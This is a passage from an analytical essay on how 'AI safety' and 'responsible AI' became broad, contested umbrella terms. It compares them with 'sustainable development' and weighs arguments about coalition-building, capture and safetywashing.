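Tasioulas is right that the text is broad, but it is less clear that the governments stretched the word "safety" to cover all of it. They mentioned the SDGs in a passage on the good that AI could do, alongside health, education, food security and clean energy, and did not call missing the goals a safety failure. They also listed safety as a separate concern from fairness and privacy, which would be odd if "safety" already included them.

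The next paragraph, on "particular safety risks", is much narrower. It covers "frontier" AI, meaning highly capable general-purpose models, along with some specialised systems that could be just as dangerous. It describes risks from deliberate misuse and loss of control, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and mentions "serious, even catastrophic, harm". *Concrete Problems* had left security aside, so misuse was an addition to its subject matter. The agenda at the end of the declaration also addresses frontier risks, by building shared scientific evidence about them and developing national policies in response.

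The signatories therefore said that everything on the long list mattered, but promised joint work on only a small part of it. Tasioulas was describing the whole list, while another Oxford professor, Brent Mittelstadt, was describing the planned joint work when he complained on the same web page that the summit had defined safety too narrowly, around long-term existential risks, cybersecurity and terrorism.

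### The first government institutes

Britain announced an AI Safety Institute at the summit, and the United States created one around the same time. Both have since changed their names. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the American institute's statement that it existed to help people understand and mitigate the "risks of advanced AI". Albergotti reported that its mandate ranged from nuclear weapons to privacy and workforce skills. The British institute tested frontier models, but its list of "safety-relevant properties" also included biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy. Both institutes planned to study a fairly narrow range of systems but a broad range of harms. People who disagreed about whether official AI safety was narrow or broad were often considering only the systems or only the harms.

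Universities were also bringing the communities together. Two weeks after Bletchley, AI safety researchers met at Stanford with people who study fairness, accountability and transparency (Stanford HAI, *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*, 2024). AI safety could still be treated narrowly, though. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, which the governor vetoed. The bill dealt with mass casualties and comparable disasters and left discrimination to other laws.

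On 21 November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). China, which had signed at Bletchley, was not a member. The network chose four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced systems, common practices for testing them, shared guidance on interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at every level of development. Most of this is technical work similar to what *Concrete Problems* proposed. But the members also said they wanted to promote "safety, security, inclusivity, and trust" and to spread the benefits of AI around the world.

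### Measuring the spread from engineering

Fearnley and Habli, of the University of York, offer the most systematic account of how much the meaning of "safety" has changed. They start from safety science, which is used to design aircraft, railways and power stations. Engineers in that field usually call a system safe if it poses no *unacceptable risk of harm*. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Removing all risk is usually impossible, so people have to judge how much is acceptable for a particular use.

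Fearnley and Habli's baseline counts only damage to human health, property and the environment as harm. Harm to health mainly means death, bodily injury and severe psychological injury such as trauma, although engineers also consider problems such as a cockpit display that overloads a pilot. Fearnley and Habli choose this baseline partly because many researchers see AI safety as a continuation of the engineering tradition. The baseline also has a settled meaning, and international standards such as IEC 61508, which covers electronic safety systems, put it into practice.

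From there, they find horizontal creep, the spread to new kinds of case, in two directions. One is towards systemic injustice, such as hiring software that disadvantages women or propaganda that weakens democratic institutions. Safety engineers had treated these as secondary, if they considered them at all. The other is towards existential risk, including the loss of human control over advanced systems. Fearnley and Habli regard this as a new category because, in addition to physical harm, it involves the loss of human agency and of humanity's capacity to create value.

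Fearnley and Habli find vertical creep, the spread of a concept to milder cases, in how AI safety treats mental health. Researchers now propose safety tests that check whether a chatbot harms its users' emotional wellbeing, and some count offensive language as a safety problem. They suggest that much of this spread comes from concern for vulnerable people, since a conversation that barely affects most users may seriously harm someone with depression.

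Two of their examples are weaker than they look. They cite a study by Qiu and colleagues as finding that more than 34.4% of participants deteriorated after talking to character-based chatbots, but those participants were simulated users, not people. They also quote the European Union's AI Act as prohibiting manipulation that causes "physical or psychological harm", but that wording comes from the 2021 draft. The law adopted in 2024 requires "significant harm", which does not suggest a lower threshold. The proposals for wellbeing tests are better evidence that some researchers have extended the term to milder harms.

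Fearnley and Habli attribute the spread mainly to technology. A nuclear plant was a largely closed system with well-understood ways of failing, whereas an AI model may change with each update, interact with millions of people and adapt its output to each of them. This plausibly explains the concern about wellbeing, but it explains the concern about existential risk less well, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had raised that concern before these chatbots existed. Fearnley and Habli compare an engineering definition with a selection of recent statements, but they do not count how often people used "safety" in each sense each year, as psychologists have done for other words. Their evidence that the meanings differ is therefore stronger than their evidence for when the change happened.

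They decline to say whether the creep is good or bad overall, but they list effects of both kinds:

- A broader idea of safety encourages developers to consider all the harms that a system might cause over its lifetime, and how those harms interact.
- It may improve "safety cases", the structured arguments that engineers write to show that a system is acceptably safe for a certain use. If "safe" can mean many things, the writers have to state which harms they have considered and for whom they have reduced them.
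- It has caused quarrels within the field. Some researchers object to including social injustice, others to including existential risk and the philosophical movements associated with it.
- It may overload the field with work and make its name almost meaningless.
- It blurs the boundary with AI ethics and AI governance, which can make it harder to decide who is responsible for a problem or to weigh safety against other values.
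- At worst, it permits *safetywashing*, in which developers present general improvements in a model's abilities as progress on safety.

Because the word "safety" has become broader, writers of safety cases must be more specific to guard against its breadth. This odd benefit is easy to lose. An engineer who has to get a safety case past a regulator will probably define the harms, but a company writing a press release is under no such pressure.

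### The dispute over the original meaning

People who disagree about the scope of AI safety often appeal to the term's earlier meaning. Yudkowsky told Albergotti that "AI extinction risk and AI bias risk are different risks" and that preventing extinction needs its own name. He guessed that people working on bias were broadening every term for extinction prevention to destroy that work, but offered no evidence of such a plan.

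Alondra Nelson, who led the work on the White House *Blueprint*, gave Albergotti nearly the opposite history. She said that academics first set out the problem of safe algorithmic systems, that "trust and safety" teams at technology companies built on their work, and that the definition was broad throughout. She thought the British institute had tried to narrow it to technical questions about future systems. By her account, the American approach was consistent with the field's past. She described that approach as covering young people's mental health, fraud against older people and the surveillance of workers.

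Fearnley and Habli agree with neither of them. They start from safety science, so they treat both extinction and injustice as additions to the meaning of "AI safety". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, also start from engineering, but they describe recent discussion as having narrowed to existential risk, neglecting decades of work on making systems robust and reliable. Harding and Kirk-Giannini favor the broad sense but concede that the catastrophic sense is as old as the phrase "AI safety".

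These histories conflict less than they seem to, because Yudkowsky's is about a phrase, Nelson's is about a body of work, and Fearnley and Habli's is about the engineering meaning of "safety". The evidence favours Yudkowsky's account of the phrase. Writers inside and outside the circle still associated "AI safety" with extinction in 2021, and Critch and Krueger noted in 2020 that people seldom applied it to fairness. Nelson has a stronger case if she means that people were trying to protect the public from harmful algorithms long before Bletchley, whatever they called it, but the existence of that work doesn't show that it was called "AI safety".

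Fearnley and Habli's claim that existential risk is an addition depends on treating AI safety as a descendant of safety engineering. Yudkowsky and Bostrom came to the subject from outside that field, so extinction was their starting point. The safety-science definition also covers extinction already, since killing everyone harms human health, even if engineers had little reason to consider it when designing brakes. A permanent loss of human control in which nobody dies is a better example of an addition.

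This history doesn't settle what "AI safety" should mean, because the first people to use a term have no special right to define it. "Sustainable", for example, has long been used outside forestry. But the governments at Bletchley were adopting a contested name. *The Siren Song of AI Safety*, published by Tech Policy Press that same month, raised the possibility that "AI safety" referred to a well-funded community more than to a concept. If so, people arguing about its meaning were also arguing about whose advice governments would take.

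### "Responsible AI"

"Responsible AI" grew out of lists of principles and never had a meaning as narrow as "AI safety" once did. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026), AI ethics gained momentum when systems already in use began to cause visible harm, and researchers and policymakers responded with high-level principles. These came to centre on fairness, transparency, privacy, sustainability and accountability.

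In *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines*, Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) examined 84 documents and found no principle that appeared in all of them. The most common themes were transparency, justice and fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility, and privacy. They also found that although the documents often mentioned "responsible AI", few defined responsibility. It could mean acting with integrity, accepting legal liability, or deciding in advance who would answer for a failure, so a company could promise to act with integrity without accepting legal liability.

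Companies built programmes around "responsible AI". Google published a set of AI principles in 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Microsoft set up an Office of Responsible AI the following year and later published an internal standard for its product teams. Such programmes could change decisions, since staff could use a standard to see what to check before a launch, but the company that wrote the rules also decided whether it had followed them. The company could also reassign the staff involved. Albergotti reported in 2024 that Google had moved 90% of its Responsible Innovation Team into its Trust and Safety team.

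By then, each umbrella term was being used to include the other. The principles that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted in 2019 call for "responsible stewardship" of AI and include safety as one of its requirements. At Bletchley, governments treated responsibility as part of safety, saying that AI should be safe "in such a way as to be human-centric, trustworthy and responsible".

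Armed forces applied the label "responsible AI" to weapons, a use that many of its earlier users would have rejected. Google's 2018 principles included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for developing and using military AI, including in weapons. Under these principles, the AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

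Military use of AI got its own summit in February 2023, nine months before Bletchley, when the Netherlands and South Korea co-hosted the first conference on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague. More than 50 countries, including the United States and China, supported a non-binding "call to action" for responsible military use, which did not prohibit any weapon. At the conference, the United States also launched a separate non-binding political declaration on the same subject.

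The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a more detailed "blueprint for action", including a provision that people must keep control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. About 60 countries endorsed it. China did not, although it had endorsed the more general text the year before. The added detail may explain the change, but one refusal isn't enough to prove it.

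## The view that a broad term lets opponents act together

Many writers on sustainable development defend the term's breadth. They argue that people who disagree about why something matters can still agree on a name for it. They can then sit on the same committees and draw on the same budget, where they have to argue about what the name requires. On this view, that argument is the useful part, and a precise definition at the outset would have kept some participants away.

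### Agreeing for different reasons

Judges often agree on who should win a case but disagree about the theory that justifies the result. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called these results "incompletely theorized agreements", and they occur in policy too. Someone who worries about biased hiring software and someone who worries about losing control of advanced AI could both support a rule that outsiders must test a powerful model before its release, without settling which danger is greater.

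Béland and Cox think an umbrella ideal can help people act together even if they don't agree on a rule, because people's interests are less fixed than they look. An employer wants profits, but it must work out whether a pollution limit will help or hurt them, and a persuasive idea can change its answer. In a phrase that Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello quote, such ideas "awaken a policy preference in the minds of actors".

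Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello explain this by distinguishing predictive beliefs, about what a policy will cause, from evaluative beliefs, about whether it is desirable. Governments can all think a policy desirable while each expects something different from it. In 2000, for example, the European Union's member states agreed to coordinate their education policies under the slogan "Europe of Knowledge". Germany and France were concerned with youth unemployment and skills, and Finland with jobs in information technology. Greece's concerns included citizenship and linguistic diversity, while Italy and Ireland stressed lifelong learning. The member states accepted common objectives and benchmarks for the first time, and none had to persuade the others to share its view.

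Emotion also matters. *Valence, Policy Ideas, and the Rise of Sustainability* argues that an idea succeeds when its valence, the emotional quality that makes it more or less attractive, matches the mood of its intended audience. Few politicians want to be against sustainability or safety, so when an advocate ties a proposal to one of these words, its opponents have to justify their opposition.

### Why the argument over meaning is useful

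A shared name is of little use unless people discuss what it requires. Jacobs (1999), in *Sustainable development as a contested concept*, defended that discussion. He considered sustainable development an "essentially contested" concept, like democracy, whose rival conceptions are all legitimate but incompatible. He concluded that disputes over its meaning are "the substantive political arguments with which the term is concerned". Connelly (2007) builds on his account in *Mapping Sustainable Development as a Contested Concept*.

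Suppose a town council is deciding whether to build a bypass through a wood. Councillors who argue about whether the road is "sustainable" are really arguing about how much the wood is worth, who would benefit from quieter streets, and how much say residents should have. Defining the word more precisely would not settle those questions. The political scientist Langhelle describes even the weak and strong standards of sustainability as "rules" for how to reach sustainable development, so economists who dispute them may be talking about the same goal.

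Jacobs identified four "faultlines" in the concept of sustainable development: which subjects it covers, how much equity matters, how far the public should be involved, and how strictly to protect the environment. He thought that people's positions on these tend to group into one radical and one conservative conception. Connelly doubts this. Conservationists have sometimes used coercion against local people to protect wildlife, in recent years in the name of sustainable development. Their approach combines strict environmental protection with little concern for justice. Britain's Fabian Society, a socialist group, promoted a programme that included equity and environmental protection but did not mention widespread public involvement. If Connelly is right, the case for a broad term is stronger, because opponents on one faultline may be allies on another and the coalition need not split into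 two camps.

Connelly thinks a term can be too loose. He warns that sustainable development is a weaker policy goal while people see it as "everything and nothing". He also criticises the popular diagram of three overlapping circles for the economy, society and the environment, because the overlap in the middle looks like a single agreed goal. He finds a triangle by the planning scholar Scott Campbell more promising. Its sides represent conflicts between the aims at the corners, and planners steer towards a centre they never finally reach.

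The dispute over meaning is therefore useful only if people know they are having it. Connelly says that governments typically present sustainable development as hard to achieve but simple in principle, and he gives the British strategy of 2005 as an example. A government that does this benefits from broad agreement on the term without having to debate what it means.

### Replies to the charge of vagueness

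Robinson (2004), in *Squaring the circle?*, compares sustainable development to terms that diplomats leave undefined so that negotiations can continue. He calls this "constructive ambiguity". He thinks any precise definition would exclude people who hold other views, so he would rather let definitions, perhaps many, emerge as people try to put the idea into practice.

Robinson's best example is certification. When companies began to describe their products as green, critics accused them of hypocrisy. This raised practical questions that no general definition could answer, such as how to weigh habitat destruction against greenhouse gas emissions or unfair labour practices. Under public pressure, the chemical and forestry industries adopted standards, and other industries followed. Companies then found that an open process, expert review and the involvement of campaign groups made their standards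 more credible and gave them more of an advantage over competitors. Some ended up working with organisations they had fought for decades. Robinson points out that this can happen whatever the companies' motives are.

Opponents acted together here, but the example supports using an ambiguous term only as a starting point. The open term gave critics a promise to hold companies to. Companies and campaigners then made progress by writing exact standards for particular products, which buyers needed to choose between two planks of timber. Robinson would probably agree, since he wants definitions to emerge eventually. He also concedes that standards do not guarantee good practice.

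Some lawyers deny that the term is especially vague. They regard sustainable development as a way of making decisions that requires whoever approves a mine or a road to consider its environmental and social effects as well as its economic ones. Principles from the Rio Declaration, such as precaution and public participation, guide the decision. The term excludes some projects, such as clearing a rainforest and leaving the people who live there poorer, but it does not specify how much forest to keep, because the right amount varies by place.

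This view is a good answer to the complaint that sustainable development can mean anything, but a weaker one to the worry that an official will consider every effect and then approve the project anyway. American agencies may lawfully do this under the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires them to study the environmental effects of major projects but not to choose the least harmful option.

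Robinson thinks that the rival views of sustainability rest on moral disagreements that research can inform but never resolve, so a community needs a way to discuss them and then make a political choice. He calls sustainability a "discursive playing field" on which people can hold that debate, and he is less interested in defending a definition. He prefers "sustainability" to "sustainable development" because many campaigners and academics take "development" to mean economic growth, and he wants a word that includes them.

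He tried such a process himself in the Georgia Basin, a region of western Canada. With 17 public, private and campaigning organisations, his team developed modelling tools that let residents explore possible futures and see which trade-offs they would accept. When he wrote, the team was still studying whether this was a good way to involve communities, so the project illustrates his idea more than it confirms it. He also accepts that conversation among interested parties may not produce sustainability, and that power and access to resources still matter.

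### The case for a broad "AI safety"

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a broad sense of "AI safety" on different grounds. In this sense, the term covers any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI. They reject two narrower views, one that limits the field to catastrophes from future systems and another that treats it as a branch of safety engineering. They ask which concept would be best to have, rather than how people already use the term. In their view, the concept should explain why the field's recognised research belongs together and should help to reduce harm.

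On explanation, they point out that much technical safety research studies present systems and has no special connection to catastrophe. Interpretability research, for example, studies how a model turns inputs into outputs, which could help uncover either discrimination or deception. They also say that a language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text. Researchers who studied only the bomb-making instructions would miss this common cause. The engineering view leaves out other recognised work, such as philosophical research on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power.

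To apply the test of reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first ranks all projects by how much harm they are likely to prevent and chooses which experts to consult on the same basis. The second considers only catastrophes from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect the first to prevent the most harm, because the other two discard some good projects before comparing them.

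They also describe a subtle kind of gatekeeping. Two teams may run similar experiments on today's models, but the team that already believes in catastrophic risk is more likely to present its results as lessons about future systems. If AI safety is defined in terms of catastrophic risk, only that team would count as doing it.

They advise AI companies not to have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, researchers on social and catastrophic harms to publish in the same places, and funders to stop expecting every project to mention catastrophe. They see this advice as continuous with earlier proposals to broaden the field, including Lazar and Nelson's. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who object to the recent focus on existential risk, also favor a broader field. Breadth also has a political advantage, because someone who finds talk of extinction far-fetched may resist a testing rule presented as protection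 against it but support the same rule as protection against fraud.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini want a broad term with limits. Their definition excludes work on whether the people who control AI hold their power legitimately, on justice for people AI has already harmed, and on using AI to help people flourish. They also note that AI safety researchers assume that an outcome is harmful and can be measured, so work that challenges these assumptions often falls outside the field. This makes their concept clearer than Robinson's, but it leaves out some of the arguments that Jacobs would have considered the most valuable, such as the one over whether an algorithm's fairness can be measured.

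The argument about reducing harm is also partly true by definition. A community that ranks every project by the harm it prevents will prevent more harm than one that ignores some projects, as long as it ranks them well. It is harder to show that a broad name would create such a community. Researchers who share a name could still distribute funding according to seniority, fashion or which group has more seats on the committee.

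### When there is something to divide

The main objection to all these arguments is that a coalition that agrees only on a word will break up when its members have to divide money or burdens. *The Co-Evolution of Sustainable Development and Environmental Justice* (1999) predicted something similar for two movements that had begun as allies. Its subtitle gives the expected sequence of cooperation, then competition, then conflict. Equity is the main concern of environmental justice but only one of five dimensions of sustainable development, alongside environment, economy, time and space. The article therefore predicted that more and more policies would satisfy supporters of sustainability but disappoint supporters of environmental justice.

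European asylum policy shows how such a break-up can happen. In 2011 the European Commission proposed a "flexible toolbox" of solidarity that let governments choose to offer money, technical help or places for refugees. Ministers endorsed the approach in 2012. When more than a million people entered the European Union in 2015, governments had to decide which countries would take responsibility for them. According to Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello, southern governments thought solidarity meant compulsory relocation. Eastern governments thought it meant help with preventing and returning unwanted migrants. Northern governments would consider relocation, but only if the countries on the border applied EU law properly.

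The Commission later withdrew compulsory relocation, but some governments suspected that any further mention of solidarity was a covert attempt to reintroduce it, so by then the shared word was probably making agreement harder.

Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello answer that a word with several meanings can hold a coalition together under the right conditions. In education, governments trusted the Commission and one another to negotiate honestly, and cooperation was voluntary. When Germany worried about interference in its schools, officials assured it that they wanted "convergence and not harmonisation". Governments later created a common framework for comparing qualifications across countries. In the asylum negotiations, each government tended to see another's gain as its own loss.

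This is only a partial answer, because the governments had much less to divide in the education agreement. Finland could pursue computing jobs without taking anything from Greece, and the governments may have trusted each other largely because so little was at stake. Tubakovic and Cino Pagliarello call their findings preliminary and present the two cases as illustrations.

Defenders could also point out that these words last. Béland and Cox (2024), in *How framing strategies foster robust policy ideas*, argue that sustainability and solidarity both became "robust", surviving changed circumstances and opponents' attempts to discredit them. But solidarity survived without producing an agreement on asylum, so its survival is weak evidence of a working coalition.

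A better defence of the word "solidarity" is that it did not create the conflict, because northern and southern European governments already had opposing interests in the asylum rules. A narrower name such as "compulsory relocation" would have driven the eastern governments away immediately. "Solidarity" at least drew attention to the problem and won support for some voluntary help. Whether that was worth the later mistrust depends on how much help the border countries received.

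AI safety researchers face a similar problem if they share a budget. Some of them fear that a broader field would neglect catastrophic risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that work on these risks would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented more harm than other work, although they suspect it does not.

Suppose a funder can afford one of two projects. One will certainly spare 2,000 people a serious harm. The other has a small chance of preventing a disaster that would do equally serious harm to a billion people. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, the second project spares 10,000 people on average and is five times as good as the first. If the chance is 1 in 10 million, it spares 100 people on average and is only a twentieth as good. Two researchers could both judge the projects on their merits and still choose differently, because they disagree about that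 chance. Defenders of a broad field can reply that sharing a budget at least requires them to explain their estimates to each other, which separate funds would not.

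## The view that a broad term lets the powerful drop its aim

A coalition can also fail without breaking up. Its members keep the shared name, but the richest or best placed among them come to decide what it requires, and they choose requirements they can meet with little change. Critics of sustainable development made this argument in the early 1990s, and critics of AI companies make it now.

If a law limits a paper mill to 50 tonnes of waste a year, an inspector who measures 60 tonnes has caught the mill breaking the law. But if the mill has only promised to use the river "sustainably", neighbours who complain about dead fish must first argue about what the promise meant. The mill can pay consultants to write a report and lend staff to the committee that drafts an industry standard, while the neighbours have to fit the dispute around their jobs. After a few years, "sustainable" in that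 valley means roughly what the mill does, and the aim of protecting the fish has been dropped without anyone voting to drop it.

A broad term can lose its aim this way because anyone may use it and no critic can prove that a user has fallen short of it. Officials still have to approve projects and companies still have to decide what to test, so somebody must decide what the term requires, usually whoever has the money, staff and data. Nobody has to lie, since the mill's manager may sincerely believe that its practices are sustainable. On this view, a term that rules nothing out does harm because it makes whatever the strongest party was going to do anyway look good.

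### Lélé and the tropical forests

In *Sustainable Development: A Critical Review*, Lélé (1991) granted that the term's breadth gave it political strength, but thought its mainstream supporters were confused about poverty, growth and participation. They assumed that poverty causes environmental damage and that economic growth reduces poverty, so they saw growth as necessary to protect nature. Lélé challenged each step. He also denied that letting people participate in a project makes it fair or necessarily leads to ecologically sound practices.

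The assumptions that poverty destroys forests and that growth ends poverty were convenient for governments, because they implied that a finance ministry pursuing growth was already protecting forests.

Lélé used tropical forestry as one of his policy examples. In the 1980s, the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) wrote that people were clearing and degrading tropical forests "mainly to satisfy the basic subsistence needs of poor rural communities". It was also alarmed that funding for tropical forestry had generally fallen. If poor farmers are the main cause, the obvious remedies are more aid, more trees for firewood and more growth, none of which threatens powerful people.

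Lélé objected to this kind of diagnosis because poverty and environmental damage can both have structural causes. For example, a farmer may clear forest because a few landowners hold the good land elsewhere, and may reach the forest on a road built for loggers. The remedies would then be land reform and fewer logging concessions, which landowners, timber companies and many governments would resist. Either set of remedies could be called sustainable development, so the term gave officials no reason to choose the harder set.

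In 1985, FAO and other international bodies launched the Tropical Forestry Action Plan. FAO later described it as one of the first international initiatives to endorse the participation of non-governmental organisations (NGOs), and said many people had hoped it would start a broad discussion of the root causes of deforestation. The NGOs' role then became one of the plan's most bitterly disputed issues. This fits Lélé's doubts about participation, because inviting groups to take part does not settle who makes the decisions.

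The example is limited evidence of capture. Small farmers cleared a great deal of forest, especially in Africa, so FAO's diagnosis was at least partly right. A sharper definition of sustainable development might not have changed the plan, since the same agencies would still have had the money. Lélé nevertheless wanted more clarity. He urged environmentalists and development activists to stop treating growth as the cure for poverty, and to work out which patterns of resource use were compatible with which kinds of sustainability and social justice.

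### Who decides what people need

Redclift (1993) argued in *Sustainable Development: Needs, Values, Rights* that the term had spread because people could use it to support so many agendas. If he was right, the confusion that Lélé wanted to clear up helped the term succeed, and many of its users had little interest in clarity.

Redclift focused on the word "needs" in the Brundtland commission's definition. The definition implies that people's needs can be known independently of development, but development changes what people need, so what counts as a need depends on "who is doing the defining". He also thought the focus on future generations let rich countries worry about their own future needs instead of how they meet their present needs at other people's expense. This is a fairer criticism of how people used the definition than of the commission, which gave "overriding priority" to the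 world's poor.

Economists had tried to make the environment count by putting a price on it, often by asking what people would pay to keep it. Redclift thought this left out much of what mattered. He cites a tribal community in Andhra Pradesh, India, that could identify 169 items it took from forest and bush land. In many such places women collect firewood, plants and water for their households, and because they sell little of this, outsiders mostly don't see its value.

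Prices also favour people with money. Suppose 1,000 households live on $300 a year each and would pay a tenth of their income to keep a forest. Their combined bid is $30,000 a year, so a timber company that expects to make $50,000 a year from the forest can outbid them. An economist could instead ask how much the households would accept to give up the forest, which might be far more than $50,000. The choice of question could therefore decide whether the forest is kept, and the households are unlikely to make that choice.

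Biswas (2005), in *Sustainable Development: Some Unanswered Questions*, complained that the United Nations system had never defined sustainable or unsustainable development "in operational terms", or said what to measure to tell whether sustainable development was taking place. He thought institutions had embraced the idea because its vagueness let them define it to suit themselves, and noted that UN agencies defined it differently. Governments can be just as selective about which of the later SDGs they stress.

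Biswas accepted that people could identify particular unsustainable practices, such as irrigation without drainage, which eventually leaves fields waterlogged and salty. But he complained that nobody could say whether a whole course of development was sustainable. The SDG indicators have since answered part of that complaint. Biswas also expected the term to fade, as "ecodevelopment" had in the early 1980s, unless somebody made it workable. Instead, ten years later, governments put it in the name of their 17 goals. The capture argument explains this better than Biswas did, because few people in any agency have reason to oppose a term that suits them all.

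One of his own cases suggests that a precise definition is not enough. In the 1970s, governments promised clean water and sanitation for everyone by 1990. The goal had a date, and anyone could see that they had missed it. According to Biswas, they simply moved the date to 2015. (The later goal was weaker still, since it aimed only to halve the share of people without these services.)

### Ethics washing and safetywashing

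Critics of AI companies use two terms modelled on "greenwashing". *Ethics washing* means using ethics to improve a reputation without letting it constrain decisions. *Safetywashing* means presenting ordinary business or gains in capability as safety work. Both charges are that a company's conduct doesn't match its words, so critics who make them need evidence of what the company said and what it did.

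Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, provide good evidence about the words OpenAI uses. They counted how often certain words and their variants appeared in 424 articles that OpenAI published on its website between December 2015 and July 2025.

| Word | 2019 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025, to July |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, safety | 121 | 64 | 384 | 687 | 322 |
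| Risk | 19 | 45 | 203 | 386 | 199 |
| Responsible | 8 | 5 | 50 | 28 | 37 |
| Ethics | 2 | 0 | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only 16 of the articles used any form of the word "ethics". The article that used it most announced a new compliance officer, and the word appeared there only in the title of his previous job at Uber. The website also tended to combine security, governance and transparency into a single story about "AI safety", while OpenAI's research papers kept them more separate.

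Wilfley and colleagues' conclusion that there was significant ethics washing goes beyond their evidence, because they did not compare what OpenAI wrote with what it did. They leave that comparison to future research. OpenAI is also an odd example of ethics washing because it hardly mentions ethics, and if it was using a word as cover, that word was "safety".

Pi (2025), in *Be Aware the Perils of Solutionism in AI Safety*, looks more at conduct and suggests that the companies' good-faith efforts may become safetywashing. Companies trying to build highly general AI also fund research on its safety, which gives them influence over the questions researchers ask. Some outside evaluators have conflicts of interest too. Pi's example is a researcher who helped draft California's SB 1047 while involved with a company that sold AI evaluations. Pi also points to the companies' cuts to their trust and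 safety teams, as Lazar and Nelson had. These cuts are the best evidence of the three because they are something the companies did. A conflict of interest is a reason to check an evaluator's results, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong.

The most detailed accusation comes from Khlaaf and West (2025) of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they accuse AI labs and some AI safety organisations of "safety revisionism", meaning that these groups borrow the vocabulary of safety engineering and redefine it.

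In traditional engineering, society first decides how much risk it will accept, and engineers then show that a system stays within that limit. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought technical experts in a democracy should measure risks and let others decide which to accept. Engineers can turn such limits into requirements for equipment. Under the strictest of four common levels, for example, an emergency shutdown system may fail at most once in every 10,000 times it is needed.

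Khlaaf and West argue that AI labs have taken over both setting safety targets and showing that systems meet them. Google DeepMind's framework for dangerous models describes "a robustness target set based on a safety case". A safety case is supposed to show that a system meets an existing target, so under this wording the developer helps to set the target for its own system. Other labs propose to show that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they give no probability and do not define "catastrophe".

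The labs have a partial defence. Engineers can test a shutdown system thousands of times, but nobody has failure rates for a kind of disaster that has never happened, so the labs may have omitted the numbers more from ignorance than evasion. This doesn't answer the objection about who decides, because a government could still choose the acceptable level of risk even if developers could give it only a rough estimate of the actual risk.

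In August 2026, the American campaign group Public Citizen made a simpler charge, accusing AI companies of warning about cyberattacks after they had blocked regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). This is the right kind of evidence for a charge of washing because it compares a company's public statements with its lobbying.

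### Different suspects

People who worry about extinction and people who worry about corporate power both fear that someone has captured the term "AI safety", but they suspect different groups. Yudkowsky suspected that researchers who study bias had broadened the term on purpose. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Albergotti that the confusion of terms benefited people "obsessed with the DEI stuff" (diversity, equity and inclusion) who were "very good at navigating bureaucracies". On his account, people can capture a term through bureaucratic skill as well as money.

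Critics of corporate power think the companies have narrowed the term. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares AI developers to car makers before Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The car makers talked about "engineering, education, and enforcement", which drew attention away from the design of their cars. The paper argues that AI companies likewise concentrate on technical qualities such as robustness and neglect harms already falling on marginalised people. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) adds that the European bodies that write AI standards are heavily skewed towards the technology industry.

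"Responsible AI" has drawn similar criticism. In *Six Problems With Talking About the “Ethical” or “Responsible” Use of “AI”*, Bender and Muldowney (2026) reject "responsible" use as an untenable middle ground. They object to the systems and the companies behind them, and say that users often mistake this objection for an attack on their personal ethics.

*Brainrot* (2026) offers evidence both for and against this view. It searched the technical documents of leading American and Chinese AI developers from 2022 to 2025 and found that discrimination and hate speech were among the main safety concerns throughout, so the companies did not simply narrow safety to technical faults or extinction. But the paper argues that they overlooked addiction and the loss of skills. One possible explanation, which fits the capture argument well, is that a company can block hateful output without losing many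 customers, whereas heavy use and dependence may be good for sales.

Some people who fear extinction also distrust the AI companies. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years, in posts that 100 million people saw, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). In an interview for *Scoop*, by Mills (2026), he said, "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners." Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, or making AI act as people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. The exchange is hard to read as public relations, and it suggests that employees can be entirely sincere about safety while competition determines how much of it they get.

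Others were more skeptical of the industry's sincerity. Later that month Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, supported slowing AI development, as did Elon Musk. The investor Roger McNamee suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI were panicking about cheaper rivals just before selling shares to the public, and that they wanted the government to ban open-source competitors in the name of safety. Legum (2026) reports this charge in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* and calls Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless".

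The evidence for McNamee's theory is mixed. OpenAI postponed its share sale and gave safety as the reason, which fits poorly with a campaign to protect that sale. In July, Nvidia had organised an open letter against restricting "open-weight" models, which anyone can download. Masnick (2026), a critic of Anthropic's position, reports that OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late and that Anthropic did not. OpenAI's signature is only weak evidence against the idea that it wanted a ban, because signing required little of it and not signing had become embarrassing.

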